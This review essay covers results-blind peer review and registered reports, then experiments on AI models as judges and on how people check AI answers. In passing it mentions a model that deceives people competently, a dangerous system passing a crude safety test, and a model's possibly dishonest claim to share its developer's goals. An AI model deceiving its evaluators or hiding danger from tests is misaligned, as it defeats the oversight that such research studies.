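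Authors who make a major change to their plan, such as a new main hypothesis, can withdraw the paper and submit it as an ordinary one, according to BITSS's *Registered Reports*. Reviewers would then see the results. BITSS also surveyed editors at the 76 journals that offered this kind of review in December 2017. Of the 36 who replied, 92 per cent thought it could reduce publication bias, and 44 per cent reported that few authors used it. Authors at the *Journal of Development Economics* chose whether to submit a plan, so any difference between papers reviewed this way and the journal's others could come from the authors rather than the review.

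Computer scientists have proposed the same change. *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) reports on a seminar about search engines and recommender systems. At the seminar, Norbert Fuhr complained that leading conferences accept only papers showing better performance. He argued that this tempts doctoral students, who must publish to graduate, to cheat when their method does not work.

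### Journalists who chose studies by their methods

The best test of whether hiding results changes people's choices comes from journalism. In *Can Results-Blind Selection Improve Science Communication?*, Tullett, Lewis and colleagues (2026) asked 413 journalists, editors, journalism lecturers and graduate students how interested they would be in reporting on real psychology studies. A random half read ordinary summaries. The other half read the same summaries without the results section and were told to judge each study by its design and conduct.

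Each participant read six summaries, in three pairs. One pair contained a finding that other researchers had later managed to replicate and one that they had not. Another paired a registered report with an ordinary article. The third paired a study supporting a disputed claim with one challenging it. The three disputed claims were that people playing a police officer in a simulation are more likely to shoot unarmed black targets than white ones, that reminding teenage girls of stereotypes about their mathematical ability lowers their test scores, and that women's preference for masculine men rises in the fertile part of the menstrual cycle. Participants had already rated how likely each claim was to be true, so the researchers could tell which study agreed with each participant's view.

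Tullett and colleagues expected eye-catching results to draw journalists towards weaker studies and studies that agreed with their views. If so, hiding the results should have strengthened their preference for replicable and registered studies and weakened their preference for studies they agreed with. The table shows average interest on a scale from 1 to 7, with both groups combined.

| Pair of studies | Interest in the first | Interest in the second | Did hiding results change the preference? |
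|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated, not replicated | 4.39 | 3.77 | No (p = 0.95) |
| Registered in advance, not registered | 4.82 | 4.57 | No (p = 0.91) |
| Agreed with the participant, disagreed | 4.97 | 4.94 | Yes (p = 0.03) |

Participants preferred the studies that had replicated, although nobody had told them which those were. The preference was equally strong whether they saw the results or only the question, the methods and the implications. Hiding the results therefore neither helped nor harmed their judgement on this point, even though an implausible result might have helped them recognise an unsound study. Some of the preference may come from visible signs of care. Open data or materials were available for 6 of the 13 studies that replicated, compared with 2 of the 8 that did not replicate.

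The third pair is most relevant to unequal scrutiny. Participants who saw the results preferred the study that agreed with their views, by 0.18 points, and those who did not see the results preferred the other study, by 0.11 points. Neither preference was clearly different from zero, but the 0.29-point gap between them was statistically significant. Its plausible range is about 0.03 to 0.55, based on the standard errors that Tullett and colleagues report.

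Even 0.29 may be too high. People who cannot see a result have no obvious reason to prefer studies that disagree with them. If their preference of 0.11 was due to chance, the best estimate of the bias that hiding results removed is the 0.18-point preference for agreeing studies among those who saw the results, which could itself be due to chance. But the studies were real and differed in other ways, so those that agreed with most participants may have been slightly less interesting for reasons unrelated to their results. In that case the 0.11 belongs in the calculation, and 0.29 stands. The researchers also tested three predictions, and a p-value of 0.03 would not survive a strict correction for three tests.

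The bias was small even before results were hidden. Supporters of the death penalty in the 1979 experiment favoured the study that supported their beliefs by about a fifth of the rating scale, while these participants did so by about 3 per cent. One reason may be that they rated how much they would like to report a study, not how good it was, and a finding that contradicts a journalist's beliefs can make a good story. Reading one study on each side of the same claim may also have made them more even-handed. The experiment therefore shows less about the rating gap than its design might suggest. More than 70 per cent of the participants were academics, and only 8 per cent of the people invited took part, so working reporters may respond differently.

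The first pair of summaries received slightly lower interest ratings without results than with them (3.95 against 4.21), a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Ratings for the second pair were almost identical with and without results.

This would be harder in practice. A newsroom could choose a study this way only if the researchers had published their methods before collecting data. It would have to commit to covering the study at that point, provided the study followed its plan and passed peer review, and then report the findings months or years later. Tullett and colleagues doubt that many newsrooms have time for this. They also planned to interview 32 of the journalists in groups about how the approach could fit into their work, and to test whether it would increase public trust.

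### Sound studies of implausible claims

Gelman raises a different objection, which he calls "the Daryl Bem problem" after the psychologist who published experiments on extrasensory perception in 2011. Suppose someone proposes a carefully designed experiment to test whether people can sense the future. If a journal accepts it because the method is sound, it will also have to accept equally careful studies of spoon bending and perpetual motion, and will end up publishing mostly null results. If it rejects the proposal because no theory supports it, and the experiment then succeeds, the journal will have missed a great discovery.

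Gelman would have reviewers consider "methods and theory or strong empirical evidence", rather than methods alone. They could reject the first experiment because nothing makes its hypothesis credible. The researchers could still publish a positive result in a journal that looks at results, and a second laboratory could then cite that result when asking a journal to accept a replication in advance. Gelman adds that good methodology includes sound measurement and a connection to existing knowledge, as well as a large sample and a registered plan.

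A simple calculation supports his demand for two studies. Suppose a claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and a clean experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a false one. A positive result raises the claim's chance of being true to 1.6 per cent, and a second one from an independent laboratory raises it to about 20 per cent. The claim is still probably false, but it is now worth testing again.

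In reply to a comment on the post, he acknowledges that researchers in psychology, economics and other social sciences can find an acceptable theory for almost any claim or its opposite. Asking for a theory may therefore exclude very little. It also leaves room for the reviewer's own beliefs. If the result is hidden, a reviewer who opposes the death penalty cannot mark down a study for finding that executions deter murder, but can still call the hypothesis of deterrence implausible. Another commenter on Gelman's post similarly argues that review before results may replace bias about findings with bias about which topics are important.

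Caution could have the same effect. An academic quoted in the survey of academics and editors predicted that journals would see each decision as a gamble and prefer "safe bets" to "long shots". Findley and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether that would be bad. Some welcomed a steady accumulation of modest tests, including a record of failed theories. Others feared that researchers would stop asking large questions about subjects such as inequality and migration, which political scientists already knew too little about.

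A journal could limit the influence of reviewers' beliefs by having authors state the question neutrally, for example "Does the death penalty change the murder rate?", and having reviewers record what they would conclude from each possible answer before they see any data. Two reviewers with opposite views might still disagree about whether the question deserves a study, but each would already have committed to how they would interpret an unwelcome answer.

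## Registered reports compared with ordinary papers

For registered reports, some journals already ask authors to decide in advance what each possible answer to their question would mean. Reviewers assess these papers, and editors provisionally accept them, before the researchers collect any data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 295 journals, mostly in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences, adopted the format between its introduction in 2013 and June 2021. The Center is an American non-profit that promotes the format.

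Enough registered reports now exist for researchers to compare them with ordinary papers. The comparisons cover many more papers than the trials with hidden results did, but authors chose the format themselves, as they did at the *Journal of Development Economics*.

### From plan to publication

*Reviewer and Author Guidelines*, a template that any journal may adapt, divides review into two stages. At Stage 1, authors submit an introduction, their methods and planned analyses, and any pilot results. Reviewers assess whether the question matters, the hypotheses are plausible, the methods are sound and feasible, and the description is detailed enough for another researcher to repeat the study. They also assess whether the authors have planned enough outcome-neutral checks, which show whether the study worked regardless of its main result.

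Authors must settle many questions that researchers often leave until they have seen the data. They state which participants they will exclude, when they will stop collecting data and how they will correct for testing several hypotheses. If they use significance tests, each test must have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect they are testing for. They must calculate this chance from the lowest available or meaningful estimate of the effect, because publication bias inflates published estimates. They also fill in a table that links each question to a hypothesis, a sample size, an analysis and an interpretation of the possible outcomes.

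Editors then reject the plan, ask for revisions or accept it in principle. Acceptance in principle commits the journal to publishing the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan, the study passes its checks and the interpretation is sensible. The authors register the plan in a repository, where they can keep it private until they submit the finished paper, and then collect the data. They also agree in advance that if they withdraw the paper, the journal may publish a short summary of the planned study, so they cannot drop a disappointing study without a public record.

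At Stage 2, reviewers read the complete paper. They check that the introduction and hypotheses have not changed, that the authors followed the procedures, that the study passed its outcome-neutral checks and that the data justify the conclusions. Editors cannot base their decision on how important, new or clear the results seem. *Demystifying Open Science in health psychology and behavioral medicine*, a practical guide, likewise tells reviewers not to reject a paper because of the direction or statistical significance of its results.

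In a registered report, authors may add analyses they did not plan, but they must report them in a separate section. If a planned test of a therapy finds no benefit, and the authors then notice one among women over forty, they can report it, and readers will know that the authors found it by searching. Allen and Mehler (2019) point out in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond* that readers of an ordinary paper assume the authors planned the analyses, so a researcher who labels some of them as exploratory only weakens their apparent value.

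### Outcome-neutral checks

Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug improves memory for lists of words. They could include a positive control, such as checking that participants remember words better when they are shown three times than when they are shown once. Repetition reliably helps memory, so if it makes no difference in this study, the memory test is probably too crude to detect an effect of the drug either. The researchers could also require that average scores are not close to zero or full marks, since a test that is much too hard or too easy cannot show an improvement.

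Reviewers tend to criticize a study's small sample only when its result is null, and they can do the same with a crude test. When a registered report includes checks on the test's sensitivity, reviewers have to decide at Stage 1, before the study is run, what would count as a sensitive test. A reviewer can still raise a new objection at Stage 2, for example that the dose was too low, but the editor can reply that it should have been raised at Stage 1. Safety evaluations of AI systems also need such checks, because a dangerous system can pass a test that is too crude to detect the danger.

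Checks can also fail by chance. If a sound study has four independent checks, each with a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, it will pass all four only 66 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance for each check, it would pass all four 96 per cent of the time. The template therefore asks authors to collect enough data for the checks as well as for the main test. Allen and Mehler report that they spent considerable time planning complex analyses they may never use, because their data failed the preliminary checks they had registered.

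### How often the hypotheses succeed

Three comparisons found that the data support hypotheses much less often in registered reports than in ordinary papers. The best known, by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), compared registered reports in psychology with a random sample of ordinary papers from 2013 to 2018 that contained phrases such as "test the hypothesis". The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers. The figure for registered reports varies between 43 and 50 per cent, depending on whether one includes replications.

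Allen and Mehler counted every clearly stated hypothesis in 113 registered reports from biomedicine and psychology, and found that the data failed to support 60.5 per cent of them. They compared this with estimates of 5 to 20 per cent in the wider literature, but call the comparison exploratory because other researchers had produced those estimates using different methods. *Correction* (Allen and Mehler, 2019) later replaced the references for the estimates. One of the new references surveys P values in the tables and figures of leading science journals rather than counting hypotheses.

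The most careful comparison is O'Mahony's (2023) doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, with topics and designs as similar as possible. Excluding papers without a recognisable hypothesis left 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary papers. O'Mahony then calculated the share of each paper's hypotheses that the data supported at least in part.

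| Comparison | Measure | Registered reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Papers whose first hypothesis succeeded | 44% | 96% |
| Allen and Mehler | Hypotheses that succeeded | 39.5% | 80–95% (estimates by others) |
| O’Mahony | Average share of a paper's hypotheses that succeeded at least in part | 46% | 78% |

O'Mahony's figures give a difference of 32 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 25 to 39. This is smaller than the 52 points Scheel and colleagues found, mostly because O'Mahony's ordinary papers reported support for their hypotheses less often. Scheel and colleagues had suspected that ordinary papers put their successful hypotheses first, which would make a count of first hypotheses look too favourable. O'Mahony also took the ordinary papers from journals that offer registered reports, and these journals may have stricter rules for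 all their papers.

Deciding whether a hypothesis succeeded takes judgement, and the coders in both studies knew which papers were registered reports. A coder who expected registered reports to contain more failures might have read an ambiguous result that way. There was plenty of ambiguity, since Scheel and colleagues found 64 different phrases introducing 97 hypotheses. O'Mahony expected reviewers to have made the hypotheses in registered reports easier to identify, but on average 69 per cent were clearly identifiable, compared with 68 per cent in ordinary papers. Still, the coding would have to be severely biased to produce a gap of 32 points.

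### Three explanations for the gap

Supporters of the format hope that the explanation is less selective reporting. Because the journal has already accepted the paper, authors have no need to hide a null result, search for an analysis that makes it significant or rewrite the hypothesis to fit the data. O'Mahony compared 12 registered reports with 12 ordinary papers and found some evidence of rewritten hypotheses in the ordinary papers but none in the registered reports. The sample is tiny, and O'Mahony says the finding needs replication.

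Authors may also save the format for hypotheses they doubt, since guaranteed publication helps most when a null result is likely. Replications are one example, because researchers often repeat studies they find hard to believe. In Allen and Mehler's sample, 66.0 per cent of the hypotheses in replications failed, compared with 54.5 per cent in new research, so replications explain only a small part of the gap.

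Riskier hypotheses in registered reports can explain only part of the difference in positive results. Suppose that a share *t* of hypotheses is true, and that each study has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a true effect and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a false one. The share of positive results is then 0.9*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*). This equals the 44 per cent found in registered reports if 46 per cent of the hypotheses are true. It cannot reach the 96 per cent found in ordinary papers, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 90 per cent of the studies would detect the effect. Ordinary studies often have smaller samples and less chance of detecting an effect, which lowers this limit further. Some null results must therefore have been left out of the ordinary papers or become positive before publication.

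The number of missing null results depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If the hypotheses in ordinary papers are as risky as those in registered reports, null results must be published about one thirtieth as often as positive ones to give 96 per cent positive results. If 80 per cent of the hypotheses in ordinary papers are true, null results must be published about one ninth as often. The same calculation is less conclusive for O'Mahony's papers. If 86 per cent of the hypotheses in the ordinary papers were true, well-powered studies would give 78 per cent positive results even if every null result were published. Riskier hypotheses in registered reports could therefore in principle explain that gap, though researchers writing ordinary papers would have to be remarkably good at guessing which hypotheses are true.

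The remaining explanation is that careful researchers choose registered reports. They might report null results wherever they publish, in which case their ordinary papers would also contain more null results than average. None of the three comparisons can rule this out.

### Ratings of quality

Soderberg and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem by drawing about half of their comparison papers from the registered reports' lead authors. The other half were on similar topics, from the same journals and around the same time. According to the Center for Open Science, where some of the study team worked, 353 researchers judged 29 registered reports and 57 comparison papers on 19 criteria. Reviewers each assessed a registered report and a matching ordinary paper, in random order, on a topic they knew.

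Reviewers first read the introduction, preliminary evidence and methods of the last study in each paper, and rated it on eight criteria, such as the rigour of the methods. They then read the results and discussion and gave seven more ratings. Finally, they read the title and abstract and gave four more.

Registered reports received higher average ratings than ordinary papers on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods, the rigour of the analysis and the overall quality of the paper. It was slight for the novelty of the question and for whether the findings would inspire new research, where the estimates were compatible with anything from a modest advantage for registered reports to a slight advantage for ordinary papers. These results give little support to critics' fear that the format produces dull research.

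The experiment cannot show that the format caused the difference, as the researchers acknowledge. Authors may choose the format for their best-planned or best-funded projects, so even two papers by the same author may differ for other reasons. The researchers also only partly concealed which papers were registered reports, and reviewers who admired the format may have been generous to any they recognised. However, reviewers who described themselves as sceptical or neutral about the format also preferred the registered reports. The large number of reviewers helps only so much, because they assessed just 29 registered reports, with about 12 reviewers for each.

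If the format did cause the difference, reviewers who cannot see the results may select better studies, or their comments may improve a study while it can still be changed. *Many Labs 5*, a large replication project, tested something close to the second possibility. An earlier project had repeated many published psychology experiments and often failed to find the original effects. Commenters blamed some of these failures on small samples and on replicators who had not followed expert advice. For *Many Labs 5*, researchers revised the replication plans, had experts review them before data collection and ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories, with a median total of about 1,280 participants per original study.

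The revised plans produced almost the same effects as the old ones, with median correlations of 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, where 1 is a perfect relationship. In these studies, the faults that commenters had found in the unwelcome replications did not explain the failures. Expert review may still improve other studies, since these plans were for replications and reviewers can do more for a new design.

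Nosek and colleagues at the Center for Open Science proposed a randomised trial to the US National Science Foundation to settle the question of cause (*NSF Science of Science Proposal*, 2022).

### Whether Stage 2 reviewers judge by results

Reviewers see the results at Stage 2, and they have some discretion. According to the template, any departure from the registered procedures, however minor, could lead to rejection, but editors may permit minor changes. Authors who meet an unforeseen problem, such as a change of equipment, must consult the editors before they finish collecting data. To change the procedures substantially, they must start again at Stage 1 or give up the format. As with the final check at *BMC Psychology*, reviewers could apply these rules more strictly to results they dislike.

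Authors can use a feedback website hosted by Cardiff University to report whether this happened. The site, Registered Reports Community Feedback, has a page for the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* that includes a question about how far reviewers and editors evaluated the paper by its results at Stage 2. Authors can answer "not at all", only as far as necessary to judge the outcome-neutral checks, or to a minor or major extent involving the main outcomes. Other questions cover whether reviewers reopened parts of the plan that the journal had already accepted, and whether they demanded unnecessary analyses.

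These are the right questions, but few people have answered them. The journal's page has 26 ratings from authors and reviewers, and on most questions only about five authors rated Stage 2. Those five gave the journal 5 out of 5 for following its policy and for keeping to the spirit of the format, compared with 4.4 and 3.9 respectively from authors at Stage 1. They are unlikely to have given full marks if they thought reviewers had punished them for their results. But the page has no ratings from authors whose papers the journal rejected at Stage 2, who would have had the most reason to complain.

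A larger sample of 77 ratings comes from Registered Reports Community Feedback's *PCI RR (Peer Community In Registered Reports)* page, which covers a service that reviews registered reports independently of journals. The average quality score was 4.6 at Stage 1 and 4.8 at Stage 2. Satisfaction is only indirect evidence, since an author with a positive result might never notice that reviewers had been lenient. The questions do not cover whether the hypotheses succeeded, so nobody can use the ratings to compare how reviewers treated positive and null results.

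A study would answer the question directly if it gave reviewers either a positive or a null version of the same Stage 2 paper, with the same small departure from the plan in both. If 30 per cent of reviewers objected to the departure in the positive version and 50 per cent in the null version, about 93 reviewers per version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Journals can make departures from a registered plan easier to check. A 2025 registered report, *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, links to its public Stage 1 plan. Its authors say they made only superficial updates and corrections, which they list in a supplement. PCI RR's reviewers assessed the paper at both stages, and *Royal Society Open Science* accepted it without further outside review. The study used data from a long-running survey of British families. Such data may predate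 the plan, so the template asks authors for evidence that they have not seen the data.

### Delays and uptake

Authors have to wait for acceptance before they can start, which is difficult for people on short contracts. *Opportunities and challenges for Registered Reports in ecology and evolution* describes how this affects fieldwork, which often has to happen in a particular season. All the registered reports its authors had worked on also needed a Stage 2 deadline extension. Allen and Mehler estimate from their own experience that the extra requirements of open research can easily double the length of a project. They note that *Nature Human Behaviour* required a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect, which may be unaffordable for a young researcher who needs expensive brain scans.

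Reviewers may also find the format unrewarding. In *A conversation on bringing the Registered Report format to Nature Communications*, Professor Trevor Robbins says that he was frustrated at first by having no data to evaluate, and that he was less satisfied with his review than usual. The referees of the political science special issue also missed the excitement of a strong finding. Reviewers' satisfaction matters because journals need willing reviewers, though it is a poor guide to the quality of a review.

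Many journals offer registered reports, but few authors use them. O'Mahony's largest sample contained 359, just over one per journal that had adopted the format by 2021, though the sample was not a complete count. *Special Issue Introduction*, about a 2021 pilot project in German election research, suggests that political scientists rarely use the format partly because they lack experience with it. The organisers therefore supported authors and reviewers throughout. They preferred registered reports to hiding finished results from reviewers because authors who don't yet know their results cannot use the scheme to get rid of old null findings.

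Because few authors choose registered reports, those who do are more likely to be unusual. The gap between registered reports and ordinary papers might shrink if every author had to use the format.

### Fairer selection and fairer readers

In these comparisons, registered reports contain many more null results than ordinary papers, and the arithmetic suggests that at least part of the difference arises because ordinary publishing filters out null results. But the comparisons measure which results are published, and that can change without anyone becoming fairer. A reviewer who judged a plan without its results may go back to treating results unequally when reviewing the next ordinary paper.

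O'Mahony's matched papers support this interpretation. They came from the same journals and period, so the same editors, and probably some of the same reviewers, handled both the registered reports and the ordinary papers. If working with registered reports had removed these people's preference for positive results, the two kinds of paper should contain similar shares of them, but the shares differed by 32 percentage points. The gap doesn't measure reviewers' bias, because authors may have caused much of it by never submitting their null results as ordinary papers.

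The ratings collected by Soderberg and colleagues could provide a better clue, because reviewers gave some before they saw the results and some afterwards. Researchers could calculate how much each reviewer's opinion of a paper changed after they saw the results, and whether it fell further for null results. The comparison would be rough because reviewers answered different questions at each step, but it would concern the judgements of individuals.

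O'Mahony also found that papers in which more hypotheses were supported received more citations, among both registered reports and ordinary papers. Some of this may be reasonable, since a positive finding often gives other researchers more to build on. It may also mean that scientists still prefer to cite positive results, even when reviewers approved the methods without knowing the results.

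## Experiments with AI models as judges and with people judging AI answers

In the experiments described so far, people judged other people's work. People now judge answers written by AI models, and AI models judge research papers and each other's answers. Someone checking an AI answer can lean towards accepting it from the start, even knowing nothing about the subject, because the model is usually right. Evidence against the answer is then unwelcome because it contradicts what the reviewer already believes.

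### Reading arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy based on the 1984 experiments. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer such questions unaided. When the researchers asked an AI model directly, it had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time.

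Participants first marked how likely they thought each answer was. Half then read two arguments the model had written, one for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model in a chat and marked the probabilities again. In this procedure the model supplies the opposing case, whereas the instruction to consider the opposite relies on readers to think of it themselves.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. The average movements in the two groups were 1.07 and 1.60. Someone who started at 50 per cent, which is log-odds of 0, would end at 74 per cent after the first movement and 83 per cent after the second.

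| Measure | Read arguments for both answers | Read no arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the model's answer (log-odds) | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Correct final answers | 73% | 69% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The arguments clearly made people more wary of the model, but the four-percentage-point difference in correct answers was not statistically significant. Neither group was more accurate than the model, which was right 75 per cent of the time, so participants would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

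People who had read both arguments did better on the questions that the model had answered wrongly. If the whole four-point difference came from those questions, which were a quarter of the total, these people were about 16 points more accurate on them. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but it comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. The planned test was whether the arguments helped people distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and it found no clear effect. The arguments may therefore have lowered people's trust in every answer, which helps when the model is wrong and can hurt when it is right. Recchia and colleagues did not see their participants lose accuracy when the model was right. However, they cite a 2024 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, with weaker AI models as judges, in which hearing both sides improved accuracy when the stronger model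 was wrong and reduced it when the stronger model was right.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people gave and what was true. It penalises needless doubt as well as misplaced confidence. People who read no arguments mostly trusted a model that was right three times in four, so their confidence was usually justified. With a less reliable model, the arguments might have improved the score.

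Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly. The researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. The other 12 included slips, one case of outside help and some apparent guesses. Participants therefore caught the model's error through their own questioning on about one in five of the 192 questions.

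The models in this experiment date from 2023, and newer ones may contradict themselves less often. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceived people competently or was consistently wrong.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then gave people more time and outside sources. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants marked their initial probabilities, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and marked the probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was again right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written for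 testing its own answer. For example, the list for a Lojban translation asked for the exact meaning of the two words on which the answer depended.

The list did not help. Participants who had it answered 73 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 per cent for those who did not. The list made people more doubtful of the model only when it was right. They moved less far towards its correct answers than people without the list did, but just as far towards its wrong ones. Poor advice may be one reason, since experts thought that only about 40 per cent of the points were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

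Online research made both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of the study, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Thorough and even-handed research should usually lower confidence in a wrong answer. The researchers suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so someone who checks those first will keep finding support for it.

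A group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, so they are the study's closest equivalent to results-blind reviewers. They also answered 73 per cent correctly. Two of them scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 other participants, while two others scored 50 and 58 per cent. The group is too small to show whether hiding the answer helps. Nobody researched a question first and then saw the model's answer, which would have tested whether people could use the answer without letting it steer their research.

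Hiding a model's answer from reviewers may not be enough, because they can often guess it. For example, a reviewer judging whether a model is honest when it claims to share its developer's goals knows in advance what it will claim. Such a guess can influence the reviewer much as the answer itself would, which Recchia and colleagues call an implicit consultancy effect. Journal referees who guess a hidden result can be influenced in the same way.

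Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, which found that people talking to a model did better than either the people or the model alone. In the reanalysis, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer the factual questions correctly. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, and it requires no skill at finding the model's mistakes.

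### Prompts to think in opposites

Researchers have also given versions of the consider-the-opposite instruction to AI models. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used Wason's rule-discovery task, in which training in opposites had helped people. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its best guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule.

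The think-in-opposites prompt told the model to pick a property of its last three numbers and propose numbers with the opposite property. The dual-goal prompt asked it to look for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. With this prompt, the feedback was the name of the rule that applied instead of yes or no. The table shows the percentage of 80 games in which each model found the rule. Models that "reason first" write out intermediate steps at length before they answer.

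| Model | No special prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer directly** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23 | 29 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| **Reason first** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35 | 46 | 50 |
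| QwQ-32B | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 78 | 78 |

Jhaveri and colleagues summarise the gain as a rise from 42 to 56 per cent, which matches the averages for the six models that reason before answering. Across all eleven models, success rose from 32 per cent to 41 with the think-in-opposites prompt and to 37 with the dual-goal prompt. The dual-goal prompt lowered the average from 19 to 13 per cent for models that answer directly. With 80 games per figure, the standard error can reach 5.6 points, so small differences within a row may be due to chance. The average gain among the models that reason before answering was statistically significant.

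The researchers also counted how often a model proposed numbers that would break the rule it had just guessed. Without a special prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B made one such test for every seven that fitted its guess. With the think-in-opposites prompt, it made about one for every two. Models that made more of these tests tended to solve more puzzles. But reasoning first raised success rates without making models more likely to run such tests, so some of the differences in success between models have other causes.

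Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on responses produced under the think-in-opposites prompt. The models kept the habit without the prompt, and part of the gain carried over to a different puzzle, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The researchers also gave the models mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong and let them retry up to five times. The small trained model eventually solved 60 per cent of the problems in one set, compared with 33 per cent for the untrained version. For a larger model the figures were 80 and 73 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

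### Recognising contrary evidence without changing the answer

A model that looks for contrary evidence must also respond to it. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this in nine models in *DERELAB*, using conversations that reveal one fact at a time. For example, a model might be told that kitylus normally glow and that a certain object is a kitylu, then asked whether the object glows. A later fact might confirm that it does or reveal that it is an exception. The names are meaningless, so models cannot answer from what they know about the world. A program works out the correct answer at every step.

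Once a model had accepted a conclusion, the researchers compared its accuracy after a fact that supported the conclusion with its accuracy after one that defeated it, and called the difference the bias gap. Nearly all the models were more accurate after supporting facts. Several correctly identified a fact as weakening the conclusion but still failed to revise it, much like the Sussex students who accepted some animal experiments and then repeated their earlier rating.

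The bias gap may not show a preference for welcome evidence. The right response to a supporting fact is to repeat the previous answer, while a defeating fact requires a new one. A model that always repeated its last answer would therefore look extremely biased, even though it ignored both kinds of fact. The bias gap also differs from the rating gap because the models judged a conclusion, not the quality of the evidence. Still, the finding matters for any prompt that asks a model to list objections, because the model may list sound ones and leave its verdict unchanged.

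### Prompts that warn against a bias

The effect of a debiasing prompt depends heavily on the bias. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of bias. One was the tendency to pick the first option, which the models did 78 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent expected by chance. Debiasing prompts reduced this strongly, improving the study's measure of independence from position by 40.5 points. The prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on errors of judgement such as anchoring. They made almost no difference to biases caused by the way information is presented.

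Accuracy rose by 5.9 points on a family that Huang and colleagues call social and belief-related. They cite the 1979 death-penalty experiment as background for this family, but their questions are about stereotypes. A model does well if it declines to use someone's background to guess which of two people did something. The gain is therefore little evidence of how the model would rate two studies with opposite results.

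Describing a bias to a model can lead it to copy the bias. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Qwen model whether they would accept a series of bets. Before some sessions, they gave the models summaries of research that described loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, as a bias. The models then showed loss aversion themselves, and more of it when the research reported a stronger effect. The prompt told them to use only the information provided, which may have encouraged them to imitate the people in the studies. Even so, the result is a reason to test any instruction that tells an AI reviewer how human reviewers usually go wrong.

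Supplying the missing evidence may work better than a warning, as Recchia and colleagues hoped when they showed people both arguments. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search a collection of documents before answering. When they added truthful but one-sided documents on 210 controversial questions, the answers of all four models moved towards the favoured side. As a remedy, they gave each model two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, together with a debiasing prompt. This moved the average answer 0.11 to 0.35 closer to neutral on a scale from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues point out that a prompt alone cannot add arguments that the documents leave out. However, a neutral answer is a sensible target only when the evidence is balanced. On a question with a right answer, a fixed quota of documents on each side could make the model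 less accurate.

### AI reviewers and the results of a paper

AI models already write many peer reviews. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed 75,800 reviews written for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A detection tool had classed 21 per cent of them as AI-generated.

AI reviewers may prefer positive results, since they learn what research looks like partly from published papers, most of which report that their hypotheses succeeded. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that AI reviewers trained on such a literature may not know enough about failed work to recognise a flawed study. It proposes comparing the reviews that models write with and without access to data on failures, but gives no evidence that AI reviewers prefer positive results.

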